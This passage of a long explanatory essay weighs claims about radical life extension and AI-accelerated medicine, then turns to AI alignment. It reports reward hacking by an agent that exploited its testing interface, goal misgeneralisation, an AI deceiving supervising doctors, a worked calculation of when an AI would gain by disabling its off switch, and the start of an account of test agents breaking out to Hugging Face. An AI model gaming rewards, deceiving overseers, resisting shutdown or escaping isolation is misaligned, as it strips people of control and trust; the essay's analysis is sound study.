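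Three patients are too few to establish safety. If the treatment seriously harmed a third of all patients, all three would still avoid serious harm about 30% of the time. Tumours could also take much longer than eight weeks to appear. The trial has no placebo group, and scores on this vision test vary from day to day and often improve with practice. As of late November, Griffin knew of no peer-reviewed results.

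Even a clear success would treat only one part of the body. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by the cancer biologist A. M. Shorrocks, argues that reprogramming is unlikely to let people live as long as they like, because the body's parts are so closely connected that slowing ageing without serious side effects would be exceedingly difficult. A dose that rejuvenates a nerve cell might do nothing in the liver or cause cancer in the gut.

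### Why a younger clock may not mean a longer life

A trial that measured lifespan directly would have to be very large. If a drug cut the death rate of 70-year-olds by 15%, adding about two years to their lives, a trial would need roughly 1,200 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At American death rates, that means following about 12,500 people for five years.

Researchers would therefore like to use biological age clocks. *Proteomic aging clocks in epidemiological studies* (Xiao, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes clocks that estimate age from proteins. To build one, researchers measure hundreds or thousands of proteins in the blood of many people of known age. A computer then gives each protein level (p) a weight (w), so that a formula such as age = a + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … matches the real ages as closely as possible. If the formula gives 65 for a person of 60, researchers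 call that person biologically older. Some clocks predict the risk of death instead of age.

A clock can predict death well and still be a poor guide to whether a treatment works. Grey hair would help a clock estimate age, but dyeing it would not lengthen anyone's life. Similarly, a drug may change the proteins a clock measures without changing what kills people. *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data*, a post on the longevity campaign website Fight Aging!, acknowledges that a clock may overestimate or underestimate a treatment's effect and that nobody can tell in advance which.

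Doctors have made this mistake before. In the 1980s they gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but in a trial reported in 1989, 7.7% of patients taking either of two of these drugs died, compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo.

The most prominent recent use of ageing clocks is an analysis of the drug rentosertib, published in September 2026. Insilico Medicine designed the drug with AI to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Rentosertib blocks a protein called TNIK, which Insilico chose because it is involved in both scarring and several processes of ageing, according to *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026).

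The analysis used blood from an earlier trial in which 71 patients received one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Arab 48's *دواء صممه الذكاء الاصطناعي يعكس مؤشرات الشيخوخة* (2026) reports that 43 patients agreed to the extra tests and the researchers could analyse 42, including some on the placebo. They measured 2,841 proteins and entered the results into six clocks. All six tended to give lower ages for treated patients than for the placebo group. The clearest difference came after four weeks, when the estimates from several clocks fell by three or four years and the estimate from one fell by about six.

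Testing three doses at three time points with six clocks gives 54 comparisons, of which 21 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about three on average if the threshold was the usual 5%. But the comparisons are not independent, because the clocks used blood from the same patients and every comparison used the same small placebo group. If that group happened to get worse, the drug would look good on all six clocks.

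Illness is a bigger problem because lung scarring changes many proteins in the blood. A patient whose lungs improved might therefore seem younger on every clock without ageing more slowly. The researchers checked for this and found that changes in lung function explained only a small part of the changes in the clocks' age estimates. The dose that helped the lungs most was also not the one that lowered those estimates most. This is some evidence for a separate effect, but the researchers said it was not enough to prove one. A fall of several years within four weeks also looks more like a quick change in blood proteins than the repair of years of damage.

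Insilico sponsored the trial, and some of the researchers work there. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* quotes the company's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, on the enormous value of adding three years to everyone's life. The analysis does not show that rentosertib would lengthen life. Vadim Gladyshev, a Harvard researcher who worked on it, said the small sample and the lack of healthy volunteers left the question open. A longer trial in healthy older people could test whether the clock readings stay low, and whether the people whose readings fall most later have fewer illnesses and deaths.

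### The case for escape velocity and the case against it

Longevity escape velocity does not require a complete cure for ageing. In de Grey's version, doctors give a 60-year-old an imperfect treatment that removes perhaps 20 years' worth of damage. By the time that person has the body of a 60-year-old again, researchers have had 20 years to work on the damage the first treatment missed. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) criticised fellow scientists, including Sinclair, for telling the public that medicine could add only about 30% to human lifespan. He thought a modest success would lead to much larger ones.

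The doubling of the hazard amounts to a rise of about 9% for each year a person ages. To cancel that rise, medicine would have to cut the hazard at every age by about 8.3% every year. Griffin reports Sinclair's estimate that progress now adds three months of life expectancy a year, which corresponds to a yearly cut of only about 2.1%.

Life expectancy can rise sharply in a single year without anyone ageing more slowly. American life expectancy rose by 0.6 years between 2023 and 2024, more than half the annual gain needed for escape velocity. Arias and colleagues attribute 45% of the positive contributions to fewer deaths from accidental injuries, a category that includes most drug overdoses, and another 11% to fewer deaths from COVID-19. Declines in deaths from heart disease and cancer together contributed less than 16%.

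The American demographer S. Jay Olshansky thinks radical life extension is implausible this century. In 2024, he and his colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and eight countries with very long-lived populations. They found that gains in life expectancy had generally slowed, and concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to reach 100. Olshansky had earlier written that medicine was offering "incrementally smaller amounts of survival time at a very high cost". Golubev (2018) quotes this remark in *Is Life Extension Today a Faustian Bargain?*, a reply to him.

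The slowdown is expected because most deaths in rich countries now happen in old age, and preventing one of them adds far less to life expectancy than preventing a child's death.

Olshansky and his colleagues state that their forecast assumes no treatment will markedly slow ageing. They can't predict from past death rates whether someone will invent one. De Grey and Kurzweil assume that researchers will invent one, that it will work in people who are already old, and that better ones will follow before the remaining damage kills those people. The evidence from mice makes a first treatment plausible, but the 26% gain is not evidence that a second and third would arrive in time.

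Olshansky's assumption fits the human evidence so far, because no drug has been shown to slow ageing in people. If escape velocity were close, death rates among people over 65 would be falling by about 8% a year, which would halve them in eight years. Americans aged 65 could expect to live another 19.6 years in 2019 and 19.7 in 2024, though the pandemic came in between.

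## How far AI can speed up medicine

A 60-year-old will benefit from a second and third generation of anti-ageing treatments only if researchers produce them within a couple of decades. Amodei forecasts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of medical progress into 5 to 10, which would make that possible. Much of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is about what could slow such an AI down.

### Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up

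Amodei lists five things that would limit scientific progress even if intelligence were plentiful: the speed of the physical world, lack of data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. In biology, he thinks the first three matter most at the start, because cells take time to grow, measurements are noisy, and it is hard to isolate one effect from thousands of others. Rules matter later, when a drug reaches clinical trials.

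Many biologists have concluded that AI can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei replies that he has in mind an AI "virtual biologist" that would do the whole job, including choosing experiments, directing people or robots to carry them out, and inventing new ways to measure things.

He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or changing living things precisely, such as genome sequencing, the gene-editing method CRISPR and CAR-T therapy. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for four reasons:

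- The same few people often make several of them, so skill seems to matter more than luck.
- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor.
- Successful projects often began small, without much money or support.
- Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so an AI could work on many at once.

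The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because even a cleverer biologist would have lacked the necessary data for much of the time between the first discovery and gene editing. Japanese researchers noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but nobody knew what they were for. In 2005 several groups found that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA. They could see the match only because other scientists had by then sequenced those viruses. CRISPR gene editing followed about seven years later.

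The first and third reasons are also open to other explanations. A scientist with one big success gets more money and better students for the next attempt. If thousands of small projects start each year and a few succeed by luck, the successes will still look like the work of ingenious people on small budgets. The fourth reason is the strongest, because it doesn't require any single experiment to go faster.

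Amodei limits his estimate to a tenfold speed-up because some experiments must follow others and each takes a minimum amount of time. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one year.

Even 100 years of ordinary progress might not achieve everything on his list. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and thinks reductions of 95% or more are possible. At 2% a year, a 95% reduction would take about 148 years.

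### The time one drug takes

Before a company can test a drug in people, it must find a target in the body, design a molecule that acts on it, and test that molecule in cells and animals. According to Hindustan Times' *An AI revolution in drugmaking is under way*, this used to take three to five years, and AI has cut it to 12 to 18 months. Human trials follow in three phases. The table gives their sizes, lengths and pass rates, using US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The last column is from BIO, an industry group that counted trials between 2011 and 2020.

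| Phase | People | Length | Drugs that move on (FDA) | Drugs that move on (BIO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | 70% | 52% |
| 2: first signs of benefit | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% | 29% |
| 3: comparison with the alternative | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | 58% |

At the slow end, the trials and the FDA's review take about seven years. With five years of discovery, the total is about twelve. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would still take seven years, so the process would be only about 1.7 times as fast (12/7).

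Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job runs s times faster, the whole job runs 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. However large s becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

| Discovery | Trials and review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7 years | 12 years | 1 |
| 1 year | 7 years | 8 years | 1.5 |
| None | 7 years | 7 years | 1.7 |
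| 1 year | 3.5 years | 4.5 years | 2.7 |
| 1 year | 1 year | 2 years | 6 |

To make a single drug ten times faster, a company would have to get from the first idea to approval in about 14 months.

Amodei thinks trials could shrink that much. He thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. The first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 took nine months. The cancer drug imatinib, which keeps most patients with one kind of leukaemia alive for many years, went from its first patient in 1998 to American approval in 2001.

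Both examples had advantages that other drugs lack. COVID-19 was spreading so fast that Pfizer's trial recorded 170 cases within about four months, 162 of them in the placebo group. Imatinib blocks a protein that drives the leukaemia, and scientists had spent three decades working out how that disease begins. Those trials could be short because researchers already knew what to target.

Companies can also run more trials at once, which doesn't bring any one drug sooner but increases the number approved each year. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year. At BIO's pass rates, approving ten times as many would require roughly 950 drugs to enter Phase 3 every year, with between 300,000 and 3 million volunteers. Jean-Philippe Vert, who runs the AI company Bioptimus, warns in Technology Networks' *AI Is Accelerating Drug Discovery, but Patients Will Prove Its True Value* that too many candidates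 will reach trials that already have trouble finding patients.

Parallel trials help least when each treatment depends on what doctors learned from the last one. Amodei's decade has room for only one generation of treatments if each generation takes eight years, but five if each takes two. De Grey's version of escape velocity needs several generations, so it depends more on how long each trial takes than on how many run at once.

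A third way to speed up medicine is to have fewer drugs fail. Based on BIO's figures and a 91% success rate at the final review, a drug entering trials has about an 8% chance of approval. A company would need 28 such drugs to have a 90% chance of at least one success. The chance of approval would rise to 15% if every drug passed Phase 1, and to 27% if every drug passed Phase 2. At 27%, the company would need only eight drugs. These counts assume that the drugs succeed or fail independently, but drugs based on the same mistaken theory would probably all fail.

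### Why a trial of lifespan is slow

Even if a drug halved the speed of ageing, a 70-year-old's risk of dying would be only about 4% lower after one year of taking it than that of an untreated person of the same age, and about 20% lower after five years. The benefit accumulates only as fast as the untreated group ages, and more computing can't speed that up.

More volunteers can make up for a short trial, but only up to a point. The next table shows roughly how many 70-year-olds a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting this drug's effect on deaths.

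| Length of trial | People needed |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.5 million |
| 5 years | 25,000 |
| 10 years | 2,600 |

A treatment that repaired damage would be much easier to test. If it gave 70-year-olds the death rate of 60-year-olds, their risk of dying would immediately fall by more than half, and a one-year trial with about 3,000 people would probably detect the drop. This supports Amodei's claim that very good treatments need smaller trials. But a one-year trial would not show whether the benefit lasted or whether the treatment caused cancer ten years later.

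Amodei guesses that the most important missing tool is a measure of ageing that stays reliable even when people design drugs to change it. The ageing-clock analysis of rentosertib did not establish that such a measure exists, and validating one would take a long trial.

### Drugs designed with AI

Rentosertib is the most complete example of AI-led discovery so far. Insilico began in 2019 by training an AI model on data about pulmonary fibrosis, and the model identified TNIK as a target. A second model proposed molecules that would attach to it, and chemists made and tested the best of them. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the developers' own paper, reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate. This usually takes about four and a half years.

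The drug then went through a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people and a Phase 2 trial in 71 patients in China. This Phase 2 trial was the one that later supplied blood for the ageing clocks. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium among the side effects. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

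A gain is unusual in this disease because existing drugs mostly slow the loss. But each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial mainly tested safety. The margins of error for the change ran from +11 to +186 millilitres for the highest dose and from −116 to +76 millilitres for the placebo, so the two ranges overlap.

IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* reports that Insilico registered a 320-patient Phase 3 trial of a drug in July 2026. AI seems to have saved the company about three years, but the drug was still only entering its decisive test seven years after the project began.

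As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that worked better than an approved drug in a Phase 3 trial. The FDA expects to decide on it in early 2027. Whether AI discovered zasocitinib depends on how "discovered" is defined. According to IntuitionLabs, the drug's designers relied heavily on physics simulations, starting around 2016, and aimed at a target that other scientists had already validated. Generate:Biomedicines has had an AI-engineered antibody, GB-0895, in Phase 3 since December 2025.

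Moderna and Merck use AI to choose which of a tumour's mutations a personal mRNA vaccine should target, and give the vaccine with an existing cancer drug. They have announced that a Phase 3 trial met its goals for keeping patients free of recurrence. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, call this perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, but point out that it guides treatment for individual patients and isn't a new way of developing drugs.

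Other candidates have failed. The software company Schrödinger stopped work on a cancer drug in August 2025 after the treatment killed two patients.

Success rates for AI-discovered drugs are encouraging in Phase 1 trials but unclear in Phase 2. A 2024 Boston Consulting Group analysis, cited by IntuitionLabs, found that 80% to 90% passed Phase 1 but only about 40% passed Phase 2. The Phase 2 figure came from just ten drugs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a more recent Phase 2 rate of 45% for companies built around AI, compared with 29% for the whole industry. It also cautions that the data are limited.

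If 85% of AI drugs passed Phase 1, 40% of those passed Phase 2, and the rest did as well as other drugs in later stages, about 18% would win approval, more than twice the usual 8%. Part of that improvement may reflect a preference for well-understood targets.

### The wrong locks

In August 2026 *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* published a review, led by the chemist Andreas Bender, that called the evidence of clinical benefit from AI "disappointingly limited". *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz 2026), written by one of the review's co-authors, explains the reasoning. The reviewers modelled equal improvements at different stages of drug development and found that raising the success rate of trials, especially around Phase 2, would help most. Most AI work goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because good data for that task are plentiful. Public databases already list more than a million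 biologically active molecules of this kind, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market.

Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, makes a similar argument. She divides the work into finding what causes a disease, making a drug that acts on the cause, and matching the drug to the right patients. AI has helped most with the second step. She says companies are getting good at making drugs that act on a chosen target, but the target is often the wrong one. In 2024, 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it, accounted for about a quarter of all drug-target pairings. Drugs that share a target will not fail independently, because they all depend on that target being the right one.

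The review covers what AI has done so far, while Amodei forecasts what a much more capable system would do. A drug that entered Phase 3 in 2026 was designed with the AI of several years earlier, so even a large advance in 2025 would barely show in approval figures yet. But Bender and Koller also object to where the effort goes, and a more capable AI would solve that problem only if it also found better targets.

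### AI in the laboratory

According to Reuters, Anthropic said in September 2026 that its AI model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then published a Copenhagen research group's account that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts can be true, since "helped" can describe many kinds of contribution. If the Copenhagen account is right, Claude built on four years of laboratory work, so the case is weak evidence that AI can replace such work.

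A randomised trial provides more careful evidence about a different task, laboratory work by novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who worked for eight weeks without human guidance. All of them could search the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. The core sequence of tasks was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy.

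Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because only nine people completed it, the trial could not rule out that AI help more than doubled the completion rate or cut it by three-quarters.

The partial results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more of the AI group than the other group reached the step. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

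Amodei's virtual biologist would direct skilled technicians and robots, so a trial with beginners does not test his main claim. The models used in the trial are also more than a year out of date. Still, the trial shows that a model with a high score on written biology questions can be much less helpful in the lab than the score suggests.

### Can intelligence replace experiments?

Language models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, but no comparable record exists of what happens inside living cells. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the objection that these models have learned human language, not the language of chemistry, physics and biology. According to the AI publication Transformer, an AI can't simulate how a disease progresses if nobody has fully recorded that process in a living body. Biologists also lack equations for a cell like the ones weather forecasters have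 for the atmosphere.

Koller points out that even the largest datasets, with measurements of hundreds of millions of single cells, cover relatively few kinds of disturbance in relatively few kinds of cell. In *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, Greka (2026) sees predicting how cells respond to such disturbances as the key to finding drug targets faster.

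Researchers cannot test every possibility. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which make about 200 million pairs. Testing each pair in 400 types of cell would require 80 billion experiments. At a million experiments a day, that would take 219 years, even without varying the dose or the patient's age.

Amodei replies that a better scientist would need far fewer experiments. Suppose one gene out of 1,000 causes an effect. Switching off one gene per experiment could take up to 1,000 experiments. A cleverer design gives each gene its own ten-digit code of zeros and ones. The first experiment switches off every gene whose first digit is one, the second does the same for the second digit, and so on. Each result reveals one digit of the responsible gene's code, so ten experiments identify the gene, and all ten can run in the same week.

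The design would fail in a real cell, because switching off 500 genes at once would almost certainly kill it. Many effects also depend on several genes acting together. Good reasoning can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, but biology limits which experiments are possible, and each one still takes as long as the cells need.

AI-run laboratories already exist for problems where experiments give quick results. In 2020, Benjamin Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool reported that a mobile robot had carried out 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, using an algorithm to choose each batch based on the results so far. It found mixtures six times as good at splitting hydrogen from water as the ones it started with. Each test gave a clear number within hours. Koller contrasts this kind of feedback with trials of drugs for brain disease, which may take years.

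Amodei expects AI to eventually find ways around slow experiments, such as cell models that predict what will happen in people. Extra intelligence could help most here. Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated in 2016 that raising the correlation between a laboratory test and the clinical result by 0.1 could help as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many molecules.

Someone must still check that the new test predicts what happens in patients. Shaywitz, who once worked on such tests at Merck, recalls that a company wanted a lot of evidence before it would stop a project because of a test result, and says that regulators want far more. A better test is also less profitable than a new drug, because competitors can use the test too. Researchers could check a test for infections or fast-growing cancers fairly quickly, but checking one for ageing would take longer.

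### Designing nanorobots by calculation

The shortage of data is less serious for diamondoid machines. Physicists know the equations that govern atoms, so a computer can generate data about a gear or a bearing by calculation. In 2025 Meta and its partners released more than 100 million quantum calculations on molecules for training AI models. An AI could probably design and test most of a nanorobot's stiff internal parts in simulation.

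Chemical reactions are harder to predict. With the most trusted method of calculating molecular energies, doubling the number of atoms multiplies the computing by about 128. Faster methods often get the energy barrier of a reaction wrong by 0.1 electronvolts or more, and at room temperature a 0.1-electronvolt error changes the predicted speed about fiftyfold. The calculation for the carbon-placing tool, which slightly favoured the wrong bond, shows how much a small error can matter. AI models trained on results from the faster methods reproduce their errors, so chemists would still have to test the reactions that a factory depends on.

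The outer surface of a nanorobot is the hardest part to design by calculation. Nobody can yet predict which blood proteins will coat a new surface or how quickly the spleen will remove the robot. Once the robot enters the body, its designer therefore faces the same lack of data as a drug designer.

Chip designers similarly simulate billions of transistors before anyone makes a chip. Their simulations are reliable because factories have carefully measured real transistors. Simulations of diamondoid gears have no such measurements behind them, because no factory has made one.

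AI might still speed up the building of nanorobots more than it speeds up research on ageing. A failed reaction shows up within seconds or minutes, so an AI with enough microscopes could try thousands of reactions a day. But the stages of building a factory would have to happen one after another, because each set of tools makes the next. For example, 30 stages of two months each would take five years, however good the designs were.

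Nanorobots would need clinical trials like any other treatment. Doctors could see within minutes whether a respirocyte was delivering oxygen, but testing a robot meant to stop ageing would be as slow as testing a drug for the same purpose.

### What people in the field expect

Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold and runs Google DeepMind, said on American television in April 2025 that AI might help end all disease within about a decade. His forecast and Amodei's are the boldest from people who know some biology, but both men run companies that sell AI.

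People closer to drug development tend to expect large benefits to come later. Koller thinks AI will eventually transform human health, but rejects the idea that existing knowledge already contains the cures. Robert Nelsen, a biotechnology investor, told Primack and Rychlewski that AI will fundamentally disrupt the industry once there is more data on cells and populations, regulatory reform and, eventually, quantum computing. Another investor, Bijan Salehizadeh, fears that AI will help mostly with statistics and paperwork, but won't change the costly work of recruiting patients at hundreds of sites.

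In City News Service's *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?* (2026), the consultant Wu Xiaoying calls the next two to three years a "critical validation window". Approval of zasocitinib would be a weak test of Amodei's argument, because scientists already knew its target mattered. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial is a better test, because AI chose the target as well as the molecule. Even a clear success would be one drug for one disease, while Amodei's forecast depends on AI finding good targets repeatedly, including for diseases that take decades to develop.

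## How a medical goal can go wrong in a powerful AI

Clinical trials are slow partly because they need so many patients. The journalist Tanit Koch reports a hypothetical example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. People ask an AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives the whole population tumours so that it can run its trials in parallel.

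The machine has no malfunction and no grudge against anyone. The harm comes about in four steps:

1. People state a goal, which is a cure as soon as possible.
2. They leave out things they care about but take for granted, such as not giving healthy people cancer.
3. The machine searches for the plan that best achieves the stated goal.
4. The best plan sacrifices what people left out, because doing so saves time and costs nothing under the stated goal.

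Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then starved. He admits he missed it in his influential 1990s textbook.

In the cancer example, the harm is a means to the goal, but harm can also be a side effect. The NZ Herald reports another of Russell's examples, in which an AI makes the oceans less acidic in a way that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

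### Scoring four plans

Cancer kills about 10 million people a year worldwide. Suppose an AI can choose between four plans and counts the deaths under each over the next 20 years. For simplicity, suppose also that a cure ends all cancer deaths at once. If the AI gives everyone tumours, it finds a cure within a year, but 10 million people die of ordinary cancers in that time and 20 million die of the new tumours.

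The table gives each plan's score in millions of deaths, so a lower score is better. In the last column, each person who gets a tumour without consenting to it counts as a tenth of a death.

| Plan | Cancer deaths only | Plus other deaths the plan causes | Plus harm without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run ordinary trials and find a cure in 15 years | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Recruit more volunteers and find a cure in 10 years | 100 | 100 | 100 |
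| Give everyone tumours and find a cure in 1 year | 30 | 30 | 830 |
| Kill everyone painlessly | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

If plans are scored only by cancer deaths, killing everyone ranks first, because dead people can't get cancer. A programmer who noticed this might also count the other deaths each plan causes. Killing everyone would then rank last, but giving everyone tumours would rank first, because it saves 70 million more lives than recruiting volunteers. Recruiting volunteers ranks first only if the score also counts harm done without consent.

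That penalty also has to be large enough. If each unwanted tumour counted as less than about 1/114 of a death, giving everyone tumours would again score best.

Programmers could keep adding requirements to the score, but they would have to think of everything. Quanta Magazine (2020) describes the same difficulty with self-driving cars. A car that puts safety above everything else drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. In San Francisco, the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh has often got stuck behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag.

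A weak AI might never think of the two harmful plans, or might be unable to carry them out. It would recruit more volunteers, as people want, so nobody would notice the flaw in its goal. A stronger AI with the same goal would find the tumour plan, and a still stronger one might find a way to kill everyone. As Russell noted in 2014, when a goal depends on only some of the things a system can change, the best solution often pushes the others to extremes.

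Suppose one in a million possible plans is harmful and scores better than all the harmless ones. An AI that examines 1,000 plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan, while an AI that examines 10 million is almost certain to find one. Good behaviour in a weak AI is therefore poor evidence that the same goal would be safe in a strong one.

### Three ways to end up with the wrong goal

Today's language models already infer that someone who asks for a cure doesn't want tumours. This makes Russell's example less convincing as a forecast, because nobody has to write down every human value for a machine trained on an enormous amount of human writing. According to the Future of Life Institute, Russell wants machines to treat a request as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what a person wants.

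An AI can understand what people want without acting on it, just as a fraudster can understand a victim's wishes. Its behaviour depends on the goals it picked up in training, and these can be wrong even when the developers' instructions are clear.

The simplest failure is a badly written goal, like the one in Russell's example. Another is rewarding a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what people want. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries different actions, a program scores the results, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. If developers rewarded a medical AI for lowering the readings of biological age clocks, it might find a drug that lowered them without lengthening anyone's life.

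*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives two real examples of this failure. An AI playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. More recently, OpenAI asked an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps) to recreate a software package. The agent found a previously unknown security flaw in its testing interface, copied the original package into its answer and received a high reward.

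An AI can also learn the wrong goal even when every reward is correct. In an experiment reported in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the AI usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. Running to the end had always earned the same reward as collecting the coin, so training could not separate the two goals.

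A medical AI could learn to satisfy the doctors who supervise it instead of making patients well. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the AI could satisfy the doctors by deceiving them. If one case in 10,000 offers that opportunity, there is about a 90% chance that a set of 1,000 training cases contains none.

Clearer wording can fix a badly written goal and better scoring can fix a bad proxy, but neither would fix a mislearned goal like the coin player's. Developers would need training cases in which the right goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour, but they may not know which wrong goals to look for.

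### Why many goals make power useful

People can fix a flawed goal if they can still correct or switch off the AI. The main reason to fear that a powerful AI would stop them is an idea called instrumental convergence. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* traces the idea to early work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Steve Omohundro and Bostrom.

Very different goals can require some of the same steps. More computers and money would help an AI cure cancer, prove theorems or run a railway, and it could do none of these things if people switched it off.

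Suppose a medical AI has a 90% chance of finding a cure if it keeps running and no chance if people switch it off. If there is a 20% chance that people will switch it off, its chance of success is 72% (0.8 × 90%). Disabling the switch would raise this to 90%, but if people caught the AI trying, they would shut it down at once. Trying would therefore improve its chances only if the risk of getting caught was below 20%.

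An AI that cared only about success would therefore cooperate only while it was likely to get caught if it didn't. It would not need to fear death or enjoy power to behave this way. The same reasoning applies even if its goal is exactly what people want. But if the goal is wrong, people have good reason to intervene and the AI has a reason to stop them. Inverse quotes Russell as saying that such a machine "becomes, in effect, an enemy of the human race".

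This argument applies only to AI systems that plan ahead, pursue results in the outside world, and give little weight to staying within their permissions. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein and then stops, so it has nothing to gain from a bigger budget. In the example above, cooperation would be the better choice at any risk of getting caught if disabling the switch carried a penalty worth more than 18 percentage points of success. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces single-minded planners or systems that respect such limits.

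### Is disaster the likely result?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, believe that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) starts from how AIs are trained. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the AI behaves well in training, but they don't write its goals into it and can't read its goals from those numbers.

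Yudkowsky and Soares expect the goals an AI acquires in training to match the intended ones only loosely. They compare training to evolution, which favoured humans who passed on their genes but produced people who use contraception and artificial sweeteners. They argue that a superintelligence with odd goals would have little use for people and could use the resources they live on for its own ends. It would also win any conflict, so developers would have to get its goals right at the first attempt.

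Evolution is good evidence that training can produce unexpected goals, but weaker evidence that those goals would be fatal. Developers can watch what an AI does and change its training, much as breeders did when they turned wolves into dogs. The argument that the first attempt must succeed is stronger, because engineers made aircraft safe by studying crashes, and nobody would be left to study an AI failure that killed everyone. Developers could still learn from smaller failures if AI improved gradually, though an AI may behave well because it is too weak to escape control.

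In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell shares the worry but is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, who he says see no way to make an AI both superintelligent and safe. He thinks it can be done, but by a long and difficult route that the industry is not taking. He is working on AI systems that are "happy to be turned off".

Amodei disagrees with the pessimists' method. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* appeared in January 2026. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. In a passage Haggstrom quotes, Amodei says people who don't build AI every day underestimate "how easy it is for clean-sounding stories to end up being wrong". He has repeatedly found it mysterious how AI systems apply what they learned in training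 to new situations.

Amodei particularly doubts that AI systems will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. The ones he has worked with are messier and pick up many humanlike traits from the text they learn from. But he thinks such unpredictable systems can still become dangerous in ways that are hard to foresee.

Haggstrom replies that nobody ever denied the complications, and that if Amodei's experience shows they will turn out well for people, Amodei should explain how. Haggstrom also warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its goals or abilities, and then even people who worked with it every day could misjudge it.

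Haggstrom is right that unpredictability is no reason to expect a good result. But it is a reason to doubt Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, since they are making a prediction about systems that nobody has built. The most important question for them and Amodei to settle is how single-minded trained AI systems become, and some evidence about this appeared in 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

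In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In their test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into software through a particular security flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

Many of the tasks were impossible because the assigned flaw could not be used to break in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Of the tasks agents discussed during the incident, 93% were among these 198.

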